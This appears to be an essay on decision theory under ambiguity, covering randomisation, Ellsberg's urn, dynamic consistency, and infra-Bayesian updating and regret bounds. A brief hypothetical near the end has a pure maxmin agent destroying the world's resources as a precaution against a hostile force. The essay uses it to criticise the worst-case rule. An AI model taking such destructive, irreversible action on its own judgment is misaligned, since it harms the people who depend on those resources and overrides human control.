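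*The Power of Noise*, a later forum post, replies that randomness can smooth out unexpected structure when we do not know the distribution of the environment. One of its examples is quicksort, which sorts a list by picking one item, dividing the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeating the process on each part. If the program always picks the first item, a list of 1,000 items that is already in order takes 499,500 comparisons. If it picks at random, it needs about 11,000 on average for any list. Always picking the first item gives the same average if the lists arrive in random order, but that is an assumption about the input. Yudkowsky, whom the post quotes, did not deny that finding the right distribution is hard work.

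Quicksort is a weaker example than it looks, because merge sort uses no randomness and never needs more than 8,977 comparisons for such a list. More thought did produce a better method here, as Jaynes would have predicted, although merge sort usually needs more memory.

In the problem of hidden costs, no amount of thought can identify a single action that matches the lottery's guarantee unless it produces new information about the costs. When only the limit on the average cost is known, every single action guarantees at most 5, while the lottery guarantees 7.33. Jaynes's principle is therefore right about expected performance under a fixed prior, if "better" includes ties, but wrong about guaranteed performance.

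Opponents who can predict the agent are a second exception, which Yudkowsky accepts. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which he wrote with Nate Soares, a man named Carl must choose where to go while Death waits wherever it predicts he will be. Death can predict any choice Carl makes by reasoning or by a pseudorandom procedure, which only looks random. A truly random coin would give him an even chance of survival, and the paper argues that it is worth a dollar to him. A quantilizer can usually use a pseudorandom draw, which is good enough if the hidden costs have no connection with it but fails against an adversary who can work out the result in advance.

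An agent's own limits give it other reasons to randomise. Icard (2021), in *Why Be Random?*, calls the Bayesian argument against randomising persuasive, but notes that the behaviour of people, animals and machines often seems random. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) summarises two of Icard's reasons for randomising as the resources that computation takes and the agent's finite memory.

In a well-known puzzle by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver passes two identical junctions and cannot remember at the second whether he has already passed the first. Leaving the road at the first junction is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving on past both is worth 1. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always drives on, he gets 1. If he leaves with probability 1/3 at each junction, he gets 4/3 on average. The puzzle involves no ambiguity, so even an expected-utility maximiser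 gains from randomising. This is consistent with the two-line proof, because the proof covers a single lottery over complete plans, while the driver makes a new draw at each junction. More thought would not help him, since he lacks the information he would need to tell the junctions apart.

Some theorists object to making rational choice depend on a coin. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) argues that a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the decision problem, and that some agents may have no independent source of randomness. This is a fair criticism of theories that require randomisation, but the maxmin rule also applies without it, and then recommends the top action, which guarantees 5. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, reviews several ways to justify random choice and concludes that it is hard to make sense of without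 accepting difficult consequences. For a maxmin agent, one such consequence is the re-tossing problem.

A more practical argument for the quantilizer is that it takes much less computation than finding the highest-scoring action. A program can approximate it by sampling some actions from the base distribution, ranking them and picking at random from the best. If the score omits something important, the extra computation spent on finding the highest-scoring action can also make the result worse, as it does for Best-of-N when N is too large. Thinking more about U is then no substitute for the lottery, but thinking more about C might be, if it reveals which actions carry the hidden costs.

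## An urn with a partial report: how a maxmin agent reverses its own plan

An agent that reapplies the maxmin rule after learning something about the world can abandon a good plan, even without a lottery. The standard example uses Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and will tell the agent only whether it is yellow. The agent must choose one of two bets, "black or yellow" or "red or yellow", and can switch after the report. A winning bet pays 1.

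### Before and after the report

Let b be the chance of black, which may be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of yellow is then 2/3 − b. Before the report, the agent values the bets as follows:

- "Black or yellow" wins with probability b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3, whatever the urn contains.
- "Red or yellow" wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which could be as low as 1/3.

The agent therefore prefers "black or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets win and the choice makes no difference. If it is not yellow, the agent updates every prior by Bayes' rule:

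P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b).

The updated probability of red runs from 1/3, when b is 2/3, to 1, when b is 0. A bet on red is now worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, so the agent switches to "red or yellow". Before the report, it wants to bet on black if the ball is not yellow, but it can foresee that it will then want to bet on red.

The reversal happens because black and yellow hedge each other. An urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, so a bet on "black or yellow" is safe. Once the report rules out yellow, the agent is left with a bet on black alone, much as it is left with a bet on one colour once Raiffa's coin has landed. But the report, unlike the coin, is evidence about the urn. The report "not yellow" was certain if the urn held 60 black balls, but had only a 1/3 chance if it held none. An agent that updates every prior and then takes the minimum ignores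 this difference.

The agent could instead keep only the priors that made the report most likely, a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler studied. Only the prior with 60 black balls remains, so black has a chance of 2/3 and the agent sticks to its plan. But it reverses itself in a companion problem, where yellow pays nothing and the agent bets on either red or black. Red is worth 1/3 and black 0 before the report, but the agent prefers black afterwards.

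Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) explain in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* why no such rule can succeed. After the report "not yellow", the two problems are identical, so an agent that considers only the remaining bets must choose the same colour in both. But an agent with Ellsberg's preferences plans to choose black when yellow pays and red when it does not. It must therefore abandon its plan in one of the two problems, whether it follows the maxmin rule or another theory of ambiguity.

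A lottery reduces the loss from the reversal but does not prevent it. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, a fair coin between red and black wins with probability 1/2 whichever colour the ball is, so the agent values it at 1/2 and prefers it to red. Before the report, though, a plan to bet on red with probability μ guarantees 2/3 − μ/3, which is highest when μ = 0, so the agent wants no lottery. If the coin is binding, departing from the plan lowers the agent's guarantee from 2/3 to 1/2, instead of to 1/3.

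### A sure loss

A naive agent picks the plan that looks best and does not expect to change its mind. Suppose it starts with a ticket for "red or yellow". Before the report, a trader offers to exchange the ticket for "black or yellow" for a fee of 0.1, and the agent accepts because this raises its guarantee from 1/3 to 2/3. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the trader offers to change the ticket back for another 0.1. The agent accepts again, because red now guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees nothing.

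A sophisticated agent foresees that it would change the ticket back, so it refuses the first offer. A resolute agent accepts the first offer and refuses the second, as planned. The table gives their payoffs, net of fees.

| Agent | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sophisticated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Resolute | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The naive agent does worse than the sophisticated one in every state. It has paid either to get back its original ticket or, if the ball is yellow, to hold a different ticket that wins in the same state. The argument works for any two fees below 1/3.

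Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a similar loss in a broader case against ambiguity aversion in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They adopt Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational for a person who does not regret it after seeing an analysis of the decision, without any new information. They argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only until people see where those choices lead when news arrives. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi defends ambiguity aversion against them but agrees that naive choice is not rational, because it can lead to dominated results.

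The sure loss therefore counts only against an agent that mispredicts its own choices. To avoid the loss, such an agent needs to learn what it will do after the report, but it can keep its prior set.

### What foresight costs

An agent that foresees its change of plan can avoid paying exchange fees, but the report still lowers its guarantee. Suppose that exchanges are free, so the agent picks a bet after the report. A sophisticated agent knows that it will then pick "red or yellow", which guarantees 1/3. Without the report it would pick "black or yellow", which guarantees 2/3. It will therefore pay up to 1/3 to stop the report or to have a clerk lock in "black or yellow". If it could choose its bet by a binding coin toss after the report, it would pay only up to 1/6.

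Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe this as aversion to information and compare the agent to a statistician who chooses not to look at the data. Siniscalchi answers that the report has two effects: it brings information, but the decision also passes to an agent with different preferences. To isolate the effect of the information, we should let the agent commit to a bet in advance, with or without the report. It is then indifferent to the report, because "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 either way. An agent that can commit never loses by receiving information, since it can commit to ignoring it.

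In a variation by Siniscalchi, the report is useful. The agent chooses between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on black, which guarantee winning chances of 1/3 and 0 without the report. With the report, an agent that can commit plans to take black if the ball is not yellow and "red or yellow" if it is. This plan wins with a known chance of 2/3, so the report raises the agent's guarantee by 1/3. An agent that cannot commit will bet on red after hearing "not yellow". Its guarantee is then back to 1/3, so being free to change its mind cancels the whole gain from the report.

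This explains the agent's behaviour well, but does not show that it is harmless. If the agent pays 0.3 to block the report and then bets on "black or yellow", it gets −0.3 if the ball is red and 0.7 otherwise. If it had listened to the report for free and bet on black anyway, it would have got 0 if the ball was red and 1 otherwise. The fee leaves it worse off in every state than a course of action that nobody prevented it from taking. Siniscalchi requires that a rational preference never select a dominated option, so the dispute is about whether an agent has an option that it knows it will not take.

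We do not usually criticise a smoker for flushing cigarettes away, although keeping them and not smoking would be cheaper. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a craving comes from outside the smoker's reasoning, whereas the ambiguity-averse agent can revise its own model of the urn. Siniscalchi finds this distinction unhelpful, arguing that an agent who disliked its model's recommendations would already have dropped the model, and that theorists should study only preferences that have survived such reflection.

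Al-Najjar and Weinstein have the stronger argument in this exchange. The smoker would be glad to lose the craving, but the agent applies the same rule before and after the report and endorses it both times. If we assume that the agent's preferences have survived reflection, no consequence of those preferences can count against them. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein show only that the agent has something to explain, not that it should give up ambiguity aversion. It could instead stop judging its bets only by what can still happen.

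### Rectangular prior sets

Economists who apply the maxmin rule over time usually remove the conflict by using a rectangular prior set. Epstein and Schneider (2002) prove in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that only such a set makes agents dynamically consistent if they satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage and consider only what can still happen.

Two quantities describe a prior in this problem: the chance m that the ball is not yellow, and the chance c that it is black if it is not yellow. In the original set, m runs from 1/3 to 1 and c from 0 to 2/3, but the number of black balls fixes both. An urn with no black balls has m = 1/3 and c = 0, and an urn with 60 has m = 1 and c = 2/3. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to add every other combination, including m = 1 with c = 0, under which the ball is certain to be red. The values before the report become:

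- "Black or yellow": min of (1 − m) + m·c = 0.
- "Red or yellow": min of 1 − m·c = 1/3.

The agent now prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the report, so it never changes its mind. But it values "black or yellow" at 0, although it knows that 60 of the 90 balls win. It also values a bet on red at 1/9, the lowest value of m·(1 − c), although it knows the chance of winning is 1/3. It would exchange "black or yellow" for a sure 0.1 even if it had no choice to make after the report.

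Epstein and Schneider analyse the same urn with a narrower range of 15 to 45 balls of the colour that corresponds to black. The rectangular set then gives "black or yellow" a value of 4/9 and "red or yellow" 1/2, so the ranking still reverses. They acknowledge this and conclude that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency "problematic" in some settings.

They also distinguish the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the prior set it uses to make decisions, which can reflect backward reasoning from later choices. On this reading, the agent values the plan at 0 because it expects to value black at 0 after the report and considers it possible that the report is certain. It does not believe that every ball might be red. This explains the value of 0, but that value is still a poor guide to a bet with a known chance of winning.

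The method suits problems where the uncertainty arises one step at a time. Suppose a price moves up or down each day, and the chance of a rise may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 on any day, whatever it was the day before. Every combination of daily chances is then possible, so the natural prior set is rectangular. In the urn, one fixed composition determines both m and c, so most combinations of m and c are impossible.

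The order of the news matters here, as it did with the early and late coins. If the agent learned from the report whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the chance of red is exactly 1/3 and the chance of black given that the ball is not red can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent would then be consistent without any change to the set.

### One bookie or two

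Grünwald and Halpern trace the reversal to a change of opponent. If the bookie has to fill the urn before the draw, "black or yellow" guarantees 2/3, and the agent should keep that bet whatever the report. But a bookie who can wait for the report "not yellow" can then choose an urn without black balls, so a bet on black guarantees nothing. An agent that switches bets after the report has therefore solved two different problems correctly.

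The value of 0 in the rectangular set requires a still more powerful opponent. This bookie fills the urn with black balls, so that yellow cannot come up, and after the report replaces them with yellow ones, so that the ball must have been red. Nobody can do this when the urn has already been filled and the ball already drawn. As with Raiffa's coin, the physical facts support modelling the opponent as someone who moves only once.

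This is a good reason for the agent not to prepare for the second bookie, but it does not quite settle what the agent should think after the report. No bookie exists in either case. The agent is still unsure how many black balls there are, and a bet on black is still ambiguous. To keep betting on black, the agent has to keep treating its choice as part of the game it was playing before the report.

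Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that opponents also explain why people make Ellsberg's choices. People often deal with someone who can manipulate the odds, and they stay cautious out of habit even when nobody is manipulating the urn. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many subjects in so many countries make this mistake. The explanation may still be true of some people, but it does not settle the normative question, since a maxmin agent prefers "black or yellow" only because it does not know the urn's composition.

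### Priors that fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original prior set and Ellsberg's preferences, and let the update depend on the plan. After the report, their agent discards priors that would make it regret the plan and updates the rest. They describe a family of such rules, and the most cautious one keeps as many priors as possible.

In the urn problem, the agent planned to bet on black. It therefore keeps only the priors with 30 or more black balls, because these make black at least as likely as red. The chance of black then runs from 1/2 to 2/3, so black is worth 1/2 and red 1/3, and the agent carries out its plan. If yellow pays nothing, the agent planned to bet on red, so it keeps the priors with 30 or fewer black balls.

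The update can also depend on options that the agent rejects. Suppose the agent could take a sure 0.6 instead of betting on a colour after the report "not yellow". Before the report, this option does not change the best plan in either problem. But for the agent to stick to its plan after the report, a bet on the planned colour must then be worth at least 0.6.

| Yellow pays | Sure 0.6 available | Planned bet if not yellow | Numbers of black balls kept |
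|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Black | 30 to 60 |
| 1 | Yes | Black | 45 to 60 |
| 0 | No | Red | 0 to 30 |
| 0 | Yes | Red | 0 to 20 |

With the sure payment, no single prior works in both problems, so the agent's view of the urn has to depend on what a yellow ball would have paid. If the sure payment were removed, one prior with 30 black balls would work in both. Hanany and Klibanoff use an example of this kind to show that the dependence is unavoidable.

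Their deliberately modest notion of consistency requires only that the chosen plan remain at least as good as the alternatives that agree with it if the ball is yellow. They prove that no maxmin update rule can always preserve the whole ranking of those alternatives, or always keep a strict preference strict. In the first row of the table, for instance, a fair coin between red and black is worth 1/2 after the report, the same as black, although the plan to bet on black was better by 1/6 beforehand. Other rules in the family avoid this tie, but in some problems every rule produces one.

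*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to other models of ambiguity aversion and to models based on regret. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) makes the approach easier to use by supplying algorithms for the maxmin case.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. They illustrate the problem with a sunk cost. Before the report, the agent can pay a fee S to make yellow pay 1 instead of nothing. Its best plan is worth 2/3 − S if it pays and 1/3 if it does not, so it pays when S is below 1/3. Suppose the ball is not yellow. The agent bets on black if the fee was 0.3, which it paid, but on red if the fee was 0.4, which it refused. Its choice of colour seems to depend on money it has already spent or saved.

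Siniscalchi points out that the fee is a distraction. If it were zero, the agent would still bet on black after accepting the change and on red after declining it. The fee affects only which plan the agent adopts, while the colour depends on how much yellow would have paid. This correction is fair, but the difficulty remains, since yellow can no longer pay anything.

Siniscalchi's further objection is that the same report about the same urn can remove nearly all the ambiguity or leave a great deal of it, depending on what yellow pays. Suppose the agent knows that the urn has at most 31 black balls. (His main example has at most 30, which produces a tie.) If yellow pays 1, the best plan is to bet on black, and after the report the agent keeps only the priors with 30 or 31 black balls, so the chance of black is between 50 and 51 per cent. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red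 and keeps every prior with 30 black balls or fewer, so the chance of black is between 0 and 50 per cent. Ellsberg and most theorists after him have treated ambiguity as a feature of the agent's information, which is identical in the two cases.

This objection is strong if the updated priors are supposed to be the agent's opinion about the urn, but weaker if they are a device for carrying out the plan. In that case, though, the agent doesn't need the device, because it can keep every prior and value each option together with the payoff that yellow would have brought, as the agent in the coin problem did with the tails branch. After the report, betting on black still counts as "black or yellow", worth 2/3. Switching to red counts as "red or yellow", worth 1/3, and the sure payment of 0.6 is worth 0.6. A resolute agent can evaluate unexpected offers in the same way, without changing its opinion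 about the urn.

The imaginary bet that *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* adds after a coin toss has much the same effect here. Suppose an agent has two priors, one with 40 black balls and one with 20. After the report, the lowest chance of red is 0.43 and the lowest chance of black is 0.40, so an agent that only looks ahead switches from black to red. With the imaginary bet added, black is worth 0.49 under both priors and red could be worth as little as 0.34, so the agent keeps its bet on black.

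### What the charge of incoherence needs

Siniscalchi sums up the choice as "two out of three". An agent can combine any two of unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency and consequentialism (looking only at what can still happen), but not all three. Epstein and Schneider restrict the set of priors, Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism, and Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and relies on the agent's foresight.

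The sure-loss argument needs few premises, but it applies only to the naive agent. Against the sophisticated agent, a critic must also assume that a plan is available even to someone who will not carry it out. That is plausible for an agent that could simply act differently, but less plausible for one that has good evidence about what it will do. Against the resolute agent, the critic must assume consequentialism. An agent with a rectangular set of priors avoids both complaints but gives up the known chance of 2/3, so the critic must insist that the agent's values respect what it knows about the urn.

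Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that agents who keep their plans violate consequentialism and that agents who abandon them violate dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff's pair of problems proves that accepting both principles rules out Ellsberg's preferences. Siniscalchi concludes that the examples express a taste for certain principles. This understates their value, because they also show the drawbacks of giving up either principle, none of which an expected-utility maximiser faces. But they give no independent reason to accept both.

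Some replies question the principles themselves. Nehring, commenting on Al-Najjar and Weinstein, agrees with much of their criticism and proposes that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity. Robust choice depends on context, so it can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions between choices. On this view, ambiguity aversion is a "semi-rational response" that results from forcing those conditions on an agent that wants robustness.

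Brian Hill's *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity: A Reappraisal* (2020) questions the decision tree instead. Hill argues that dynamic consistency should apply to the news the agent itself expects, not to a tree drawn by a theorist. An agent then turns down free information only if it would spoil other information the agent had expected to receive. The original prior set would suit someone who expects to hear first whether the ball is red, and a report about yellow conflicts with that expectation. This explains well why an unexpected report can upset a sensible plan, but it helps less when the agent knew from the start that it would hear about yellow.

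For that agent, resoluteness is the answer with the smallest drawback. A resolute agent keeps the guarantee of 2/3, pays nobody to withhold the report, and uses the report where it helps, as in Siniscalchi's variation. The drawback, as with Raiffa's coin, is that the agent's choice after the report depends on something that can no longer happen, here a payment for a yellow ball.

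## An agent built to keep its plans: infra-Bayesian updating

The resolute agent keeps its bet on black because it remembers what a yellow ball would have paid. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy, who also worked on quantilizers, and Alexander Appel proposed a way to store this memory in the agent's beliefs, so that the agent keeps to its plan by ordinary maximising. They call the theory infra-Bayesianism and intend it for AI systems that learn about a world too complicated to model exactly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes the problem as an agent that does not or cannot consider its true environment possible when it starts to learn. An agent that is part of the world it studies has this problem, because a complete model of that world would have to include the agent itself.

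An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore describes only some features of the world. It might fix every second digit of a sequence at 0 and leave the other digits open. The hypothesis is a prior set containing every distribution with that feature, and the agent applies the maxmin rule to this set.

### Measures with a constant attached

Bayes' rule sets the probability of everything a report rules out to zero, then scales up the rest until it adds up to 1. With several priors, as in the three-colour urn, the scaling discards the probability that each prior assigned to the report.

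Kosoy and Appel's agent does not scale each prior separately. It keeps an unnormalised measure m, whose total is the probability that the prior gave to the report. This is not enough by itself. If the urn has no black balls, the total is 1/3, so no bet can earn more than 1/3, and the prior looks like a bad case. But the agent would probably have drawn yellow under that prior, and won. The agent therefore attaches a constant c to each measure, which records the expected utility on branches that the news has closed. Its belief state is a set of such pairs, and an act f is worth

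V(f) = min over (m, c) of [Σ_s m(s)·u(f(s)) + c].

At the start, each m is an ordinary prior and each c is 0, so this is maxmin expected utility. When the agent learns that an event E has happened, it updates as follows:

1. For each pair, it adds to c the utility that its plan would have earned in each state outside E, weighted by m.
2. It sets m to zero outside E and leaves it unchanged inside.
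3. It rescales the whole set so that a sure 0 inside E is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. This means subtracting one number from every constant and dividing all the measures and constants by another, which leaves the ranking of acts as it was.

In the urn, red has probability 1/3, black has probability b, and yellow has probability 2/3 − b. A yellow ball pays 1 whichever bet the agent holds. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the measure assigns 1/3 to red and b to black, and the constant is 2/3 − b. The table shows three of these pairs of measure and constant.

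| Black balls in the urn | Measure of red | Measure of black | Constant | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The lowest value is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, as before the report, so the agent still wants to bet on black. The third step changes nothing here. Using a fair coin to choose between the two colours is worth 1/2, which is less than 2/3, so the agent doesn't want to use one.

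If yellow pays nothing, every constant is 0. Red is worth 1/3 and black 0, so the agent bets on red, again as planned. The third step raises the value of red from 1/3 to 1, even though the ball may well be black. The rescaled value is therefore useful only for comparing the remaining options, and is not a chance of winning.

The same update applies to Raiffa's coin. Suppose the agent plans to bet on red after heads and on black after tails, and the chance of red, r, is between 1/4 and 3/4. After heads, the measure gives r/2 to red and (1 − r)/2 to black, and the constant is (1 − r)/2, the expected winnings from the tails branch. Before rescaling, a bet on red is worth 1/2 and a bet on black 1/4, the same values the agent found earlier by counting the tails branch, so it bets on red as planned and does not prefer to toss again.

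### What the agent has to carry

The update works because the constant restores what the report removed. Before any rescaling, an option's value after the report equals the value it had beforehand as part of the whole plan, so the two rankings cannot conflict. The agent makes the same choices as a resolute agent that evaluates each option together with the payment for yellow, but it can forget the closed branches because one number for each measure summarises them all. Kosoy and Appel also prove that updating on two reports in turn gives the same result as updating once on both.

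Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, which discard priors, infra-Bayesian updating can always preserve the whole ranking of plans, because it does not have to end with a plain prior set. It also partly answers Siniscalchi's objection that the same report should not remove more ambiguity in one problem than in another. Whether yellow pays 1 or nothing, the measures after step 2, which record the agent's evidence about the urn, are identical, and only the constants, which record its stake in the closed branch, differ.

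The agent still gives up consequentialism, since its choice of colour depends on what a yellow ball would have paid. The constants also depend on the agent's goals and on its plan. Someone with different goals can use a Bayesian's probabilities unchanged, but would have to work out new constants to use an infra-Bayesian belief state. An agent whose own goals had changed would also need new constants, and it might no longer remember the branches needed to work them out. Kosoy and Appel suspect that an agent that can always get from any situation to any other would lose little by forgetting everything except its current situation, but the urn problem does not meet that condition.

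Infra-Bayesian updating answers every version of the charge of incoherence that relies on a sure loss or on aversion to information. Nobody can get the agent to pay to exchange tickets and then pay again to reverse the exchange, and the agent never pays to avoid a report. Infra-Bayesian updating provides no new argument against a critic who thinks that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, because it drops that premise.

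Kosoy and Appel reply to the question of why the agent should listen to its past self by pointing out that one could ask a Bayesian the same thing, since priors are subjective and nothing forces today's beliefs to follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule and the infra-Bayesian update both give the later choices that the earlier self would have imposed if it could. But the parallel is incomplete. In a problem like the urn, an expected-utility maximiser that follows Bayes' rule carries out its plan while considering only what can still happen, so it never has to choose between the two principles.

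Their other reason comes from problems with predictors. One such problem is counterfactual mugging, which appears in Brittany Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for, say, $10. After heads, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after tails. A policy of paying is worth $45 on average, yet an agent that has seen tails and considers only what can still happen will refuse. Even an expected-utility maximiser does badly here if it ignores the closed branch, because the payment on that branch depends on what the agent does after tails. In the urn, a yellow ball would have paid the same whichever colour the agent goes on to choose, so counterfactual mugging gives little support to counting that payment.

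Someone who programs the agent before the report has a better reason, because they want the highest guarantee for the whole plan and the constants secure it. But this is a reason to build such an agent, and a consequentialist can accept it while denying that the agent's later choice is rational in itself.

### A random device inside the environment

The agents in the 2020 theory never randomise directly. Kosoy and Appel explain that a random policy requires random bits that the environment can neither read nor influence, which is too much to assume about a machine inside the world. To run a lottery, an agent instead chooses to use a device with particular odds, observes the result and then acts. The device is part of the environment, so the agent's hypotheses describe it. They may specify that the device is fair and private, or leave open that it is biased or that an opponent can see its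 output.

The dispute between state-by-state and result-by-result evaluation thus becomes a question about the agent's beliefs, as it did when the coin was part of the state. The device provides a full hedge only if its result is independent of the state under every distribution in the prior set.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies the same idea to repeated choices. In a multi-armed bandit, an agent picks one of several options, called arms, in each round and learns from the results. Kosoy's adversary sees the chosen arm before it picks the distribution of outcomes, so tossing a coin between arms does not raise the guarantee for a round. But an arm can itself be a lottery. The adversary then sees the odds but not the draw, and the lottery may guarantee more than any fixed act. Kosoy concludes that the theory with random decisions is a special case of the theory without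 them, where the arms are lotteries.

### Learning what can be guaranteed

So far the agent has known its prior set. In Kosoy's bandits, it has to discover it. Each hypothesis assigns every arm a set of outcome distributions, and one hypothesis is true. On every round, the adversary may pick any distribution from the true set for the chosen arm, in the light of everything that has happened. If v is the highest expected reward per round that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis, the regret over N rounds is

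N·v − (the lowest expected total reward to which the adversary can hold the agent).

Regret here measures the shortfall from a guarantee, whereas Savage's rule for the treatment problem measured it from the best choice in each state.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one district make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The city can learn the total but not the split. The problem has the same structure as drawing from an urn that someone refills before every draw with the same share of red balls and any mixture of black and yellow. An agent can learn the share of red from experience, and therefore how much a bet on "black or yellow" guarantees, but it can't use the last mixture of black and yellow to predict the next.

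Kosoy proves a bound on regret under four assumptions:

- A hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of each arm.
- The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too abruptly.
- A finite list of parameters describes all the hypotheses, and the equations are linear in these parameters.

The regret is then at most of order

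(R/S)·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√N + D_Z²·C,

leaving out logarithmic factors. D_Z is the number of dimensions of the parameter space, D_W the number of independent equations for each arm, and C the range of the rewards. R measures the size of the parameters, and S measures how steeply the sets of permitted averages meet the edge of the outcome space. The number of arms does not appear and may be infinite. Because √N grows more slowly than N, the average shortfall per round tends to zero, and four times as many rounds roughly halve the bound on it. If the hypotheses are clearly enough separated, the regret grows only with the logarithm of N.

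The algorithm behind these results is optimistic in choosing a hypothesis and pessimistic in choosing an arm. Among the hypotheses that the data have not excluded, it takes the one with the highest guarantee and plays the arm with the best worst case under that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is too optimistic, the data eventually exclude it. The algorithm never randomises its choice of arm.

Ellsberg's three-colour urn satisfies the restriction to equations, because its only constraint is that red has probability 1/3. A two-colour urn with a chance of red anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4 does not, because with two outcomes a set defined by equations contains either one distribution or all of them. The restriction reflects a real difficulty with inequalities, since Kosoy found that simple problems in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

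Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, drop the linear structure and ask which families of hypotheses an agent can learn. They use the decision-estimation coefficient, which roughly measures how much regret the agent must risk under hypotheses that its actions would not let it distinguish from its current estimate. The coefficient gives upper and lower bounds on regret. These bounds do not match, but together they determine which families allow regret to grow no faster than N raised to some power below 1. For linear problems like those above, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of the square of that dimension.

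Appel and Kosoy also study episodic tasks, in which the agent moves through a series of situations and then starts again. With S situations, A actions, episodes of H steps and T episodes, the regret is at most of order H·√(S³·A·T), compared with H²·(S·A·T²)^(1/3) in earlier work, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If we also ignore constant factors, the new bound is better once T exceeds about S⁷·A/H⁶. With 10 steps per episode, that is 20 episodes for 10 situations and 2 actions, but a billion for 100 situations and 10 actions. The algorithm is not computationally efficient either, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T.

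Their algorithm does draw its actions at random, for a reason similar to the one in Ke and Zhang's two-stage model. The regret bound has to hold for every hypothesis in the family, but the true hypothesis is fixed before the agent draws. Within that hypothesis, nature's choice may depend on the action. Randomising can therefore protect the agent against not knowing which hypothesis is true, even where it doesn't protect it against nature's choice within a hypothesis.

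An earlier post, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, called the general guarantees then available "pretty weak", though it suggested the theory might bring better ones closer. The later bounds are a clear advance, but they cover problems that start afresh on every round or episode, so they do not help an agent that can make an irreversible mistake while it learns. They also provide little evidence for or against the update rule, since the bandit algorithms track which hypotheses fit the data and keep no constants for closed branches. Kosoy has remarked that, in practice, good learning algorithms seem more important than a good update rule.

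### Objections to the worst case

Critics of the theory ask why an agent should plan for the worst case, since people don't choose careers on the assumption that they will have a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent assumes the worst case only within each hypothesis, and can assign ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses themselves. If w_i is the probability of hypothesis i and V_i(f) is the guaranteed value of plan f under it, the plan's overall value is Σ_i w_i·V_i(f). A hypothesis under which every plan ends equally badly adds the same amount to each plan's value, so it doesn't affect the choice.

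This deals with hopeless hypotheses, but not with those under which an extreme precaution would help. Suppose a hostile force might turn the world's resources against the agent, and the agent could prevent this by destroying them. Let destruction be worth 0.5 in any case, and let ordinary behaviour be worth 1 if there is no such force and 0 if there is. A pure maxmin agent destroys the resources. If the agent instead assigns probabilities to the two hypotheses, it behaves normally as long as it thinks the hostile force is less likely than not. That is sensible, but it results from the probabilities, not the maxmin rule. A Bayesian can fairly ask why an agent that can assign a probability to a hostile force can't assign one to the colour of a ball.

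Kosoy replies that the agent should assume the worst only about what it can never learn. If the same urn is used for every draw, the agent can learn its composition, so each possible composition can be a separate hypothesis with its own probability. If someone refills the urn as they please before each draw, past draws don't help predict the next one, and the set of priors remains. This distinction is principled for an agent with a long future, but it helps less with a single draw from Ellsberg's urn, where the agent has no time to learn even what is learnable.

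Kosoy and Appel argue for assuming the worst case rather than the best because only the worst case gives a guarantee. If the true environment fits a learnable hypothesis, the agent eventually earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees. The guarantee need not be low, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under all of them earns on average about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees, or more. In the refilled urn, suppose nobody ever adds a black ball and the agent's hypotheses include the hypothesis that there are none. "Red or yellow" then always wins, and the agent has to learn to choose it, although its broader hypothesis guarantees only 2/3.

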